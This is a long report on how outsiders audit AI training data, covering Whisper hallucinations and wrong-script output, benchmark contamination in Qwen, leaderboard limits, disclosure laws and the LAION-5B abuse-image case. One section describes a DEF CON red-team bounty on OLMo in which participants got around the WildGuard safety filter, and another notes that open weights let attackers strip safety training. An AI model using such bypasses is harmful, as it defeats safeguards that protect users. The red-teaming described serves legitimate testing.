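*Careless Whisper* gives limited evidence linking Whisper's invented transcripts to YouTube training data. It cites a news report that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos as training text for GPT-4, but this does not show that Whisper itself was trained on YouTube. Only 8% of the invented transcripts were in the category that includes thanking viewers and imitating YouTubers, and the violent ones have no such obvious source.

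Whisper is known to produce text that nobody spoke, and to do so more often when people pause. Some of the phrases are typical of video subtitles. A possible explanation, still untested, is that it learned this from subtitles over silent or musical passages. To test this, someone would have to count how often such passages in the training set came with text that nobody spoke.

### Repairs that need only the weights

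Because Whisper's weights are public, other researchers have looked for the fault inside the model. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) is the study of three attention heads that Akeret cites. The researchers played Whisper 8,732 short clips of city noise, such as air conditioners and street music, and it produced text for all but a handful. More than half the time, the text was just "so". They then switched off the decoder's 20 numbered heads one at a time and in combinations.

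| Change to the model | Noise clips with text | WER on clear read speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| Heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 switched off | 28.91% | 15.87% |
| Whole decoder retrained on noise | 0.01% | 100% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 retrained on noise | 15.51% | 2.19% |

The last row is a good repair, but the researchers located the fault less precisely than "three heads" suggests. Each number refers to one head in every layer of the decoder, and heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection. Switching off a fourth harmful head also made the inventions slightly more common, so the heads' effects don't simply add up.

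Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, intervened instead in the encoder, which processes the sound before the decoder writes anything. They found a pattern of activity there that distinguishes clips likely to produce invented text, and shifted it while the model was running. This cut the rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33% for the same version of Whisper, large-v3. If changes to either half of the model can suppress the fault, a successful repair in one half does not prove that the fault began there.

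Software can delete some hallucinated phrases from a transcript without access to the model's weights. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists the phrases Whisper most often hallucinates, for use in such a filter. Wang and colleagues object that this kind of filter may also delete things people really said.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, where most clips contain speech. They also vary with the sounds chosen. For example, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of only 40.3% for large-v3 in another test.

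### Transcripts in the wrong script

Some recognisers write a language in letters that its readers don't use. This is a format mismatch that anyone can detect from the output alone, even without a correct transcript to compare. Rahman (2026), in *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, measured it with a simple fraction:

script fidelity = letters in the expected script / all letters in the output

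The exact count also includes digits and other symbols, but not spaces or punctuation. Rahman tested ten models on ten languages from FLEURS and calls it "script collapse" when the average falls below 10%. This happened in 21 of the 100 model-language pairs, 20 of which involved Whisper. Meta's MMS and Seamless models stayed at about 99% or above in every language.

| Language | Expected script | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 | Main wrong script |
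|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Bengali | 1% | 96% | Devanagari |
| Somali | Latin | 0% | 100% | Arabic |
| Georgian | Georgian | 41% | 100% | Latin |
| Malayalam | Malayalam | 0% | 1% | Devanagari |

Rahman had told Whisper which language to expect, so it was not simply misidentifying the language of each clip.

The paper warns that a recogniser can have an excellent WER and still produce unreadable text, but its results contain no such case. Every combination that collapsed had a WER of at least 96%, so a developer who looked at the WER would have known that something was badly wrong, but not what it was. Users had already complained on Whisper's public discussion pages about output in the wrong script.

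Nobody outside OpenAI can establish the cause. Rahman suggests that Whisper's training data may have included Somali written in Arabic letters, but says that this can't be checked because the data isn't public. OpenAI's language detector may also have labelled Arabic recordings as Somali, as it had labelled English recordings as Welsh. Someone who reads both languages could find some evidence by checking whether the output consists of Somali or Arabic words, but only the training files could confirm either explanation. OpenAI evidently improved Whisper's output in three of the four languages between versions, but its documentation does not explain how.

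The one collapse outside Whisper was in Google's Gemma 4, which wrote Urdu mostly in Devanagari when Rahman asked for a transcript in the original language. It was easier to fix than Whisper's, since naming the script in the prompt raised Gemma's fidelity from 6.5% to 97.0%.

### Half a test question

The best-known way to infer contamination in a language model without its training data is to give the model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tried this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which have open weights but secret training data. They wanted to explain other researchers' finding that Qwen's maths scores improved during reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random, while those of Meta's Llama did not.

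Their method was as follows:

1. Cut each question off after 80%, 60% or 40% of its length.
2. Have the model continue the text, always choosing the most probable next token.
3. Count how often the continuation matches the missing part exactly.
4. Separately, count how often it contains the correct answer to the full question.

One question from MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7. Llama completed it as a different question. Nobody could deduce the rest of the original question from those opening words, so Qwen's training data must have contained it.

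This table shows how often each model completed a question exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The two newest benchmarks are a convincing control, because Qwen should have completed some of their questions too if it were merely good at guessing how maths questions end. The models did complete a few of the new questions when 80% of the text was visible, so the shorter prompts are the better test.

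Wu and colleagues argue that contamination explains the puzzling results with random rewards. They generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked, and on these only correct rewards reliably helped Qwen. This supports their explanation, but long arithmetic differs from competition maths, and they also gave partial credit for near misses. The evidence that Qwen had memorised test questions is stronger than the evidence that memorisation explains the random-reward results. The paper reports similar memorisation in Qwen3, the next generation, so Alibaba does not seem to have removed the questions from its training data.

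A positive result from this test is about as trustworthy as finding the question in the training data. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because a model may have trained on a question without being able to recite it, or may have trained only on a translated or paraphrased version. Llama's 3.8% on MATH-500 amounts to 19 questions, which suggests that it trained on some of them too, but nobody can tell how many others it trained on and cannot recite.

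A direct search of the training data, like the one done for Olmo 3, also identifies the file and training stage in which leaked questions appear, but it doesn't show whether the model has memorized them. Running both the search and the truncation test on the same fully open model would show how many leaked questions the test misses. Wu and colleagues could not measure this because they compared Qwen only with Llama, whose training data is also closed.

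### Why a leaderboard cannot rule out contamination

The Open ASR Leaderboard ranked 86 speech recognisers on 12 datasets in March 2026. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, say that they can't fully guarantee that no model has trained on the test recordings. They rerun each newly submitted model's test script, which confirms the score but does not show what the model was trained on. The test sets are all public, and most developers on the list do not publish enough for anyone to check whether their training data overlaps with these sets.

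One of the organisers' two partial safeguards is to use several datasets in each category, so that a model that does suspiciously well on one of them stands out. This fails if a model has trained on all of them or if the advantage is small. The ten best English systems had average word error rates between 5.42% and 6.05%, so even a modest leak could change their order.

They also include at least one dataset per category whose licence forbids commercial use, such as the TED talks. The licence should deter companies from training on the dataset, but they can still collect the same talks from the web by accident, which is why OpenAI's team had to look for overlaps with TED talks in Whisper's data.

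Srivastav and colleagues suggest adding private test sets. These can be useful, as when private recordings on the Turkish leaderboard exposed the weakness in Gündüz's model. But everyone else has to trust whoever holds the recordings. The choice of holder would matter for the Open ASR Leaderboard, because its paper has co-authors from NVIDIA, which supplied 18 of the ranked models.

### A bug bounty for an open model

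Outsiders may not use training data even when it is public. In August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI let visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, look for flaws in OLMo, whose training data was public. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days, submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400.

A flaw meant behaviour that contradicted OLMo's documentation. At first the judges sent most reports back, usually because they showed one example of a known weakness rather than a systematic failure. They later introduced $50 prizes for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic evidence. One security engineer won $2,350, almost a third of the total, mainly by finding ways around WildGuard, a separate model meant to block harmful requests. Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it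 made up, although its documentation could be read as supporting that use.

Most of the accepted reports came from people typing prompts into a web page. McGregor and colleagues do not mention anyone using the training data. This was hardly a fair test of open data, because the rules rewarded finding contradictions between the model's documentation and its behaviour, and most participants wanted to get past the filter. Reading trillions of tokens would not have helped them much, and OLMoTrace did not yet exist. Still, skilled and motivated outsiders had access to the data and apparently found prompting more rewarding.

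More important, participants had not been told how the organisers had connected the WildGuard filter to OLMo. While judging the reports, the panel discovered that the set-up was unexpectedly permissive. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system only prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made the filter easier to defeat. Participants could observe the effect but could not explain it without knowing the configuration.

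The developers quickly changed the documentation to rule out legal advice. They did not retrain the model but planned to use the reports for later versions.

### Confidential access for selected auditors

With access to a company's training files, a trusted outsider could settle several of the questions these audits leave open within a day or two. A search for the MATH-500 questions would show whether Qwen's training data contained them. A count of alphabets would show whether Whisper had trained on Somali in Arabic letters. The outsider could also run such checks on recordings that the company could not legally publish.

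As with the Pitt corpus, restricted access to AphasiaBank was enough for research that others can check, because Koenecke and colleagues published Whisper's transcripts and their own labels. But unlike the people who run AphasiaBank, a developer who opens its files to an auditor has a stake in the result, and it also controls most of the conditions of the audit.

The developer might supply the wrong files, even by accident. An auditor who received a freshly prepared copy of Marin's maths data, instead of the outdated copy used in training, would have wrongly cleared the training data. Developers could partly address this by publishing hashes of their training files when training begins, which was part of what Gensyn did for Open-1B. The files could stay private. An auditor could then confirm that nobody had changed the files since, but not that the list of files was complete.

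The contract that gives an auditor access to closed training data may limit what the auditor can report, and other researchers can't repeat the search. If the auditor looks only for word-for-word matches and reports that a benchmark isn't in the training data, nobody else can check for paraphrases.

Some questions about training data can't be answered by searching it. To find out whether the five companies had trained on too little Black speech, an auditor would have to estimate how many of the speakers were Black. Training recordings rarely come with that information, so someone familiar with African American English would have to listen to a large sample.

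Auditors with confidential access depend on developers to invite them back. McGregor and colleagues want legal protection for people who test models without an invitation. That would make black-box audits safer to carry out and harder to suppress, but it would not give auditors access to the training data.

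## What publishing costs and how many developers do it

Few large AI companies let outsiders search their training data. The best-known survey of their openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which American academics have run since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company either publishes or doesn't.

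Seven companies each filled in a report about themselves. The researchers compiled reports for the other six companies from public documents, partly with an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then object to their scores or publish more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The final average was 41 out of 100. Twelve indicators covered how companies acquired their training data. Another five covered the size, languages and subjects of the data, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether someone else could rebuild it from the description.

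| Company | How it acquired data | The data itself |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Without IBM, the average in the last column would be about 8%. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release their weights, but they published only one of the five facts about their data, its size. IBM was also the only company to release code that others could use to train its model. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data.

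The average score was 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a deterioration. Some companies stopped publishing things they had published before. But the researchers also made many indicators stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged, so the two averages are not really comparable. The researchers score only companies, which leaves out the Allen Institute, Marin and the Swiss developers of Apertus, who publish far more than most.

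*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) still relied on the 2025 edition in October 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, gives a newer but much smaller count. None of the 16 notable open releases it covers came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla also praises a Swiss model for being published in full, so that model was presumably not among the 16.

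### What people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measured openness by use instead. The researchers had people label 2,875 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, which account for about half of all downloads there.

| Training data | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
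| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

These are shares of downloads, not of developers. The columns don't add up to 100% because the paper lists only the categories that changed significantly. The fall doesn't show that individual developers became more secretive, because the kinds of models people download also changed. Until 2022, about three quarters of downloads were of small models that classify or compare texts. People have since moved to models that generate text and pictures, which are more valuable and more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

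None of these surveys counts faults. An indicator for data access shows only whether people can inspect the data, so IBM would have scored the same even if much of its data had been mislabelled. Counting the faults reported in each model wouldn't help much either, because people find more faults when they can search the training data, as they did with Olmo. A fair test would give equally skilled auditors the same amount of time with several models, provide the training data for only some of the models, and compare what the auditors found.

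### Copyright

Apart from the slower training that Open-1B needed, developers probably worry most about copyright when they consider publishing their data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Zingg and colleagues point out that anyone can search an open dataset for their own work, but proving that a closed model trained on it is harder. In 2023, for example, authors suing Meta quoted the company's own paper on the first Llama model, which listed a collection of pirated books among the model's training data. Meta won that case in 2025, when the judge ruled that its use of the plaintiffs' books was fair.

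Secrecy reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Anthropic had not published its training data, but the details of its downloads came out in court.

According to Zingg and colleagues, legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data. They add that users could lose access to a model or become liable themselves, and that a model used by a government may attract more lawsuits. Developers can filter out protected works or make a model less likely to repeat its training text, but both methods are imperfect, and nobody knows whether courts will accept them. It is safer to use only material whose owners have already allowed any use.

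### Three licensing choices in speech

Gaido and colleagues applied a strict licensing rule when they compiled MOSEL, a list of speech data in the EU's 24 official languages. They accepted recordings in the public domain and those whose licence requires only a credit. They rejected licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations, and "share-alike" licences, which require anyone who adapts the material to release the result on the same terms.

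They also checked the terms of the recordings inside each dataset, as well as the dataset's own licence. GigaSpeech, a large English dataset, has a permissive licence, but they left it out because it contains YouTube videos whose own terms are restrictive. They left out two collections of Bible recordings for the same reason.

Eighteen datasets remained, with 950,000 hours of speech, more than the 680,000 hours used to train the original Whisper. But 47% of it comes from one collection, YouTube-Commons. When Gaido and colleagues inspected that collection by hand, they found wrong language labels, inaccurate transcripts and videos containing only music. They had not made the dataset and needed its files to find these faults. A black-box audit of a model trained on it might have found that the model transcribed speech poorly, but not why.

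They report no correction by the collection's makers. But when Papi and colleagues later used 16,000 hours of it for FAMA, they removed the music and replaced the transcripts with new ones from Whisper.

The licensing rule also narrows the range of speech. Without YouTube-Commons, more than three quarters of MOSEL's hours are recordings from the European Parliament, and most of the rest are audiobooks. A recogniser trained on these will have been trained on few telephone calls or family conversations. The hours are also spread unevenly across languages, with 17 hours of Irish and more than 500,000 of English.

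An experiment in Maltese shows that such data can still be useful. Gaido and colleagues had about 16 hours of speech with reliable transcripts, too few to train a recogniser, so they added thousands of hours transcribed by Whisper, which is very bad at Maltese.

| Model | WER on Common Voice | WER on FLEURS |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 80.8% | 73.8% |
| Trained on MOSEL's Maltese data | 39.4% | 38.9% |
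| The same, with bad transcripts filtered out | 23.8% | 24.5% |

The filter removed transcripts that looked hallucinated and recordings in other languages. It cut the error rate by more than a third, which is good evidence that those faults mattered. The comparison with Whisper is less fair, because the list includes training material from both test collections.

FAMA follows the same licensing rule with 152,000 hours of English and Italian. Papi and colleagues compared it with other recognisers on three test sets:

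| Model | Hours of training speech, all languages | English WER | Italian WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMA medium | 152,000 | 8.0% | 12.3% |
| OWSM v3.1 medium | 180,000 | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| Whisper medium | 680,000 | 12.3% | 17.7% |
| Whisper large-v3 | about 5 million | 7.8% | 11.4% |

A developer can keep to open licences and still come close to the best Whisper model, at least in two languages with plenty of training data. But FAMA's training data included other recordings from all three collections used to test it. Most of its lead over Whisper medium in English comes from an audiobook test, and 44,600 hours of its training data came from the same collection.

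Ngo and colleagues, who developed OLMoASR, accepted more legal risk to get more varied speech. They took their million hours from the public web without limiting themselves to open licences. They published identifiers rather than recordings and strongly recommend using the data only for academic research. They advise against using it in any product without first investigating the legal, privacy and fairness risks. An auditor can work within those limits, but a company building a corrected recogniser from the same data may not be able to.

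The two papers' figures can't be compared to find out how much the open licences reduce accuracy. Both papers tested Whisper large-v3 on the English part of VoxPopuli, but Papi and colleagues report a word error rate of 7.1% and Ngo and colleagues report 9.5%, probably in part because they used different settings for choosing each word. That gap is larger than the difference between many of the models in either paper.

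### Voices

Published text can expose people's addresses or medical histories, but developers can remove at least some of these automatically. Removing names from a speech dataset still leaves the voices, which acquaintances can recognise and software can match to other recordings. Software can also imitate a voice, and in 2023 Microsoft researchers showed that a system called VALL-E could do this passably from three seconds of someone's speech.

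People who donate recordings to Common Voice know that strangers will download them, while people whose videos end up in a web collection usually haven't agreed to that. Mozilla asks anyone who downloads the Common Voice recordings to promise not to try to identify the speakers, but it can do little if someone breaks the promise.

Software can disguise a voice before publication, but this may remove information an auditor needs. Researchers needed the original background noise to find that classifiers could detect Alzheimer's disease from the silent parts of recordings, and a study of accents needs the original pronunciation. Restricting access, as with the Pitt corpus and AphasiaBank, is a better way to protect sensitive recordings.

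Besides privacy, some communities want control over who uses their recordings. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds Māori speech models under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. MOSEL's rules would presumably exclude these recordings, because they require that anyone be allowed to use the data for any purpose.

### Dead links and withheld data

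Publishing links instead of files reduces some of these risks, but the linked material and its licence can change or vanish. Zingg and colleagues mention a collection of Finnish news whose terms changed after release. Such a change could leave a developer unable to use data that was acceptable when training began.

If developers publish links to videos rather than downloadable copies, a speaker who no longer wants strangers to hear a video can end public access by deleting it, but auditors lose access too. Developers could publish a hash of each file with the links and leave the files with an archive that admits approved researchers. An auditor could then check that the archive holds the right version.

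Other data never becomes public because its owners refuse to release it. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that high-quality proprietary data improves models, so a developer who uses only data it can publish may end up with a worse model. Some developers publish most of their data and keep the rest private. This is a reasonable compromise, but an outsider who finds no fault in the published part learns nothing about the rest. The developer could run searches on the private part for outsiders, but they would have to trust the results.

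### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The worst known harm from an open training set involved images. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of links to almost six billion images with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel could not legally download and look through suspect images, so he selected entries that LAION's own software had scored as probably unsafe and had a matching service compare them with fingerprints of known abuse images. A Canadian child-protection organisation helped confirm the results. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations had confirmed about a thousand. The true number was probably higher, partly because nobody could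 check the many links that had stopped working.

Publishing the list did harm because it gave anyone the addresses of illegal images, and people who downloaded the pictures to train a model could unknowingly have acquired some. But Thiel, an outsider, could find the images only because the list was public. Prompting an image generator could not have shown whether its training data contained such images, since a generator may be able to produce one by combining innocent pictures of children with adult pornography. Developers who secretly collected pictures from the web may also have illegal images in their training data, and no outsider can check.

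LAION withdrew the list that month. In August 2024 it published a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. This did not change the models already trained on the old version. Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model from Hugging Face at about the same time, but other people uploaded copies. Longpre and colleagues list one copy as the second most downloaded of the models created on the site between August 2024 and August 2025.

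### Attackers and test sets

Publication can also help people misuse a model. Zingg and colleagues conclude that published weights help attackers most, because anyone who has them can cheaply remove a model's safety training. Data and code help less, though an attacker who knows which websites a developer collects data from, and how it filters that data, can use this knowledge to plan an attack. Researchers can use the same information to strengthen a model, but the fixes are hard to apply to copies people have already downloaded.

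Zingg and colleagues therefore suggest deciding separately whether to release weights, data and code, and think that open weights and code with closed data may sometimes be best. That would still have exposed the fault in Whisper's normaliser, but not the mislabelled Welsh data. A developer could also withhold only the dangerous material and publish the rest, such as lists of Norwegian transcripts, which are not much use to an attacker.

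People who publish tests face a different problem, because later models train on them. Once a benchmark's questions and answers are online, other people copy them into larger collections, as happened with the maths questions that Marin inherited from Dolmino. An open licence permits this, and Gaido and colleagues list part of the FLEURS benchmark as training material.

Some benchmark makers add a distinctive string of characters to their files so that developers can find and remove them from training data. Others publish the files only in encrypted form. Both methods rely on developers to cooperate, and neither works if someone copies the questions without the string. Qwen2.5 could not recite the newest maths tests, which suggests that new or private questions are safer.

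### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content of any new general-purpose model. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official six-page form. Developers first give details about themselves and the model, then about each kind of source: public and private datasets, web pages, users' data and machine-generated data. In the last part, they describe how they respected copyright owners' objections and removed illegal content.

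Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only five completed training data summaries by 12 January 2026. In March, their *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reported that four of the five passed their assessment and that Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. The summary for Apertus got top marks throughout. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, although the law already applied to their new models.

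At that time the European Commission could not yet punish anyone. Its powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

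The Act exempts open-source developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their model, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". They still have to publish the summary. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the model's design and instructions for use under a free licence. Publishing the training data isn't required, so the exemption gives developers no reason to do it.

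California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) explains that developers must post a "high-level summary" covering 12 kinds of information about the data behind any generative AI system released to the public since January 2022. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" or set up a way to check compliance. xAI argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets, and has appealed after a federal court rejected its challenge in March 2026.

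Penalties in California are small. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, expect the state to enforce the law through its unfair competition rules, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer who admits to using copyrighted books could lose far more in a lawsuit, so disclosing too little may be cheaper. Orr calls the first disclosures under the two laws broad and vague at best. OpenAI's California page, for instance, lists its data sources as the public internet, licensed datasets, users, human labellers and machines.

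No one is likely to check what developers write in these summaries, either. Shen and colleagues compare the summaries with American food labels. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, it found 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random testing.

### Whether a summary would have exposed the faults

A summary would almost certainly not have exposed a wrong spelling standard. Neither law requires developers to state which written form of a language their data uses, so a developer whose Norwegian transcripts were in the wrong standard could truthfully write "Norwegian". The EU's rule may not apply to a speech recogniser, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a model trained only to transcribe speech as an example of one that is not general-purpose.

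A summary of the training data makes a copied test file only slightly more likely to be discovered. A summary of Marin 32B's data might have named the Dolmino dataset, and a reader could then have searched it and found the GSM8K questions, but only because Dolmino was public. The summary could also have contained honest mistakes. Orr complains that developers write such documents afterwards and turn a messy process into a tidy story. Anyone who summarised Marin's data from its corrected code would have wrongly reported that the test file was excluded.

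Shen and colleagues worked out the least access that each purpose requires. To find out whether a test question is in the training data, an outsider needs at least a service that answers yes or no when given a piece of text. No current law requires one. To judge how well the data represents a group of people, an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. The same distinction applies to the faults described so far:

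| Fault | Official summary | Yes-or-no search | Random sample | Scoring code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in the wrong written standard | No | Perhaps, by searching for typical words | Yes, if common | No |
| Test questions copied word for word | No | Yes | Very unlikely | No |
| Reworded test questions | No | Only if it also finds similar text | Very unlikely | No |
| A normaliser that deletes vowels | No | No | No | Yes |

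The AI Act requires training data for high-risk systems, such as some medical ones, to be as free of errors as possible, and Shen and colleagues suggest that leaked test questions could count as errors. But developers don't have to publish that data, and the EU has postponed the rule until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

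Without requiring full publication, lawmakers could ask developers for something more useful than a summary, such as about 300 randomly chosen transcripts per language. That would probably be enough to reveal any fault that affects one in a hundred transcripts. The developer could publish the text without the audio, so nobody could copy the speakers' voices, and 300 short excerpts would add little to its copyright risk. A Norwegian reader could check the Norwegian sample in an afternoon. This check would have missed the mislabelled Welsh, however, because its English captions looked like the translations they were supposed to be. Only someone who played the recordings would have noticed that the speech was English too.
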